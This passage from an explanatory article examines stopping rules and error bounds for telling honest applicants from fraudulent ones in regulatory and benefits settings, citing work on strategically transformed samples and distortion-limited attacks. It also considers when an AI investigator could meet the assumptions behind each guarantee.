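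The regulator doesn't need to know what the trials cost or how badly the company wants approval, both of which the company might misstate. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest setting the minimum at the expected benefit of a conventional trial. In their simulations, based on data from past clinical trials, companies could provide that benefit with over 48% fewer observations on average and save nearly $6 million.

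This guarantee holds on average over all possible results, so a particular approval may still rest on weak evidence. Under the company's best plan, once the trial has run long enough, it can stop as soon as the results barely favour the treatment. The proposal also assumes that the company commits to its plan and that both sides start with the same beliefs about the product, so it doesn't cover a fraudulent applicant, who already knows the truth.

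### When no stopping rule can work

If fraudulent applicants can reproduce the evidence that honest ones produce, no stopping rule based on that evidence can separate them. To see why, let $H$ and $F$ be the probability distributions of the complete file for honest and fraudulent applicants, after any gaming. Whatever the rule, it approves some set of files $A$. It wrongly refuses honest applicants at a rate of $1 - H(A)$ and falsely approves fraudulent ones at a rate of $F(A)$. The two error rates add up to

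$1 - H(A) + F(A) = 1 - [H(A) - F(A)] \ge 1 - d(H,F)$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest possible value of $H(A) - F(A)$. If the distributions are identical, $d$ is 0 and the error rates add up to exactly 100%. A rule that approves 90% of honest applicants then also approves 90% of fraudulent ones. Searching longer, stopping at random or using a better language model doesn't help, because all of these only change how the investigator uses the same evidence.

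The table applies the bound to the running example, in which honest applicants get clean results 90% of the time. The last column uses a formula from Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, in *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*. They prove that $2\ln(1/\delta)/d^2$ independent results are enough to keep both error rates at or below $\delta$, where $d$ is the distance for a single result.

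| Clean results among fraudulent applicants | Distance for one check | Lowest possible sum of error rates after five checks | Checks that are enough for 5% error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 27% | 38 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 58% | 150 |
| 85% | 0.05 | 85% | 2,397 |
| 90% | 0 | 100% | No number |

In practice, the investigator fails well before forgeries become perfect. When forgers get clean results 85% of the time, the investigator can in theory tell them from honest applicants, but this requires checking 2,397 independent records, and no applicant has that many. A sequential test that controls only false approvals would need fewer checks, but honest applicants would still face about 275 on average.

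Zhang and colleagues also consider which evidence the agency should count. Honest and fraudulent applicants can each turn what they have into some kinds of document but not others. The agency can separate the two groups in the long run if and only if there is some set of documents that honest applicants can produce more often than fraudulent ones. Suppose honest applicants receive a salary through a bank in 90% of months and fraudulent ones in 50%, but anyone can write an invoice for any month. If the agency accepts either bank records or invoices as proof of income, everybody can prove income every month. If it accepts only bank records, the distance is 0.40 again. Finding such a set is easy in this example, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general.

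Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, define the security margin as the largest average change per item that an applicant can make to look honest while an investigator with enough items can still make both kinds of error as rare as it likes. They prove that this margin equals the earth mover's distance between the honest and dishonest distributions, which is the smallest average change that turns one into the other.

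Suppose the monthly bank deposits of honest applicants follow the same pattern as those of fraudulent ones but are 600 higher. The security margin is 600 a month. A fraudulent applicant who can pass an extra 600 a month through the account, perhaps by borrowing it from a friend and returning it in cash, can look honest indefinitely, but one who can manage only 500 will eventually be detected. Barni and Tondi find that the margin is the same if the investigator knows the two patterns only from past examples. Their proof assumes that the months are independent and that the investigator looks only at how often each amount occurs.

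### Evidence that applicants cannot copy

An agency can escape this limit by adding evidence that the applicant doesn't control. Suppose fraudulent applicants can copy every document perfectly, but the agency can get bank records directly from the bank. In the running example, those records are clean for 95% of honest applicants and 10% of fraudulent ones, so this check raises the distance from 0 to 0.85. If the agency refuses only applicants with adverse bank records, it wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants and accepts 10% of fraudulent ones. It couldn't achieve these error rates with copied documents, however many it collected.

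Digital signatures can give a document some of the same protection even when the applicant delivers it. If a bank signs a statement, the applicant can't change it without invalidating the signature. But an applicant can still send a biased selection of genuine items (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019), so the agency should name the months for which it wants statements.

Penalties also depend on the agency seeing evidence that distinguishes fraudulent applicants from honest ones. Without it, any penalty falls on both equally often. A null-deterring contract has the same problem, because an honest applicant's expected reward would also be no more than the entry cost. Penalties therefore deter fraud only if the agency sometimes looks beyond the copied file, for example in random deep reviews that use outside records.

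The table compares the guarantees. The numbers of checks refer to the running example with an evidence threshold of 20.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Cost to honest applicants | Could an AI investigator meet the assumption today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of fraudulent applicants ever reach the threshold, whenever they stop | Applicants can't alter or hide results, and the probabilities are right | About nine checks on average | Yes for records it fetches itself, if the agency has reliable past cases for calibration |
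| Applicants without merit can't expect to profit | The same, and entry costs enough relative to the reward | The entry cost as well as the checks | Sometimes for licences and grants, rarely for benefits |
| The 5% limit survives some forging | At each check, the forged share is at most 10% | About 15 checks on average | Only if it draws checks at random from records that applicants mostly don't control |
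| The agency gets at least 32% of the best option's average value | Competing applicants may withhold information but don't lie, and the agency knows how they decide | The best applicant may lose to one who came earlier | Rarely, and only in competitions for a single prize |
| Research has a minimum expected benefit | Both sides share the same initial beliefs, and the applicant commits to a plan | More research than the applicant would choose | Possibly for product trials, but not for fraud investigations |
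| None | Fraudulent applicants can copy all the evidence | Honest applicants are refused as often as fraudulent ones | This describes any case that rests only on documents the applicant can forge perfectly |
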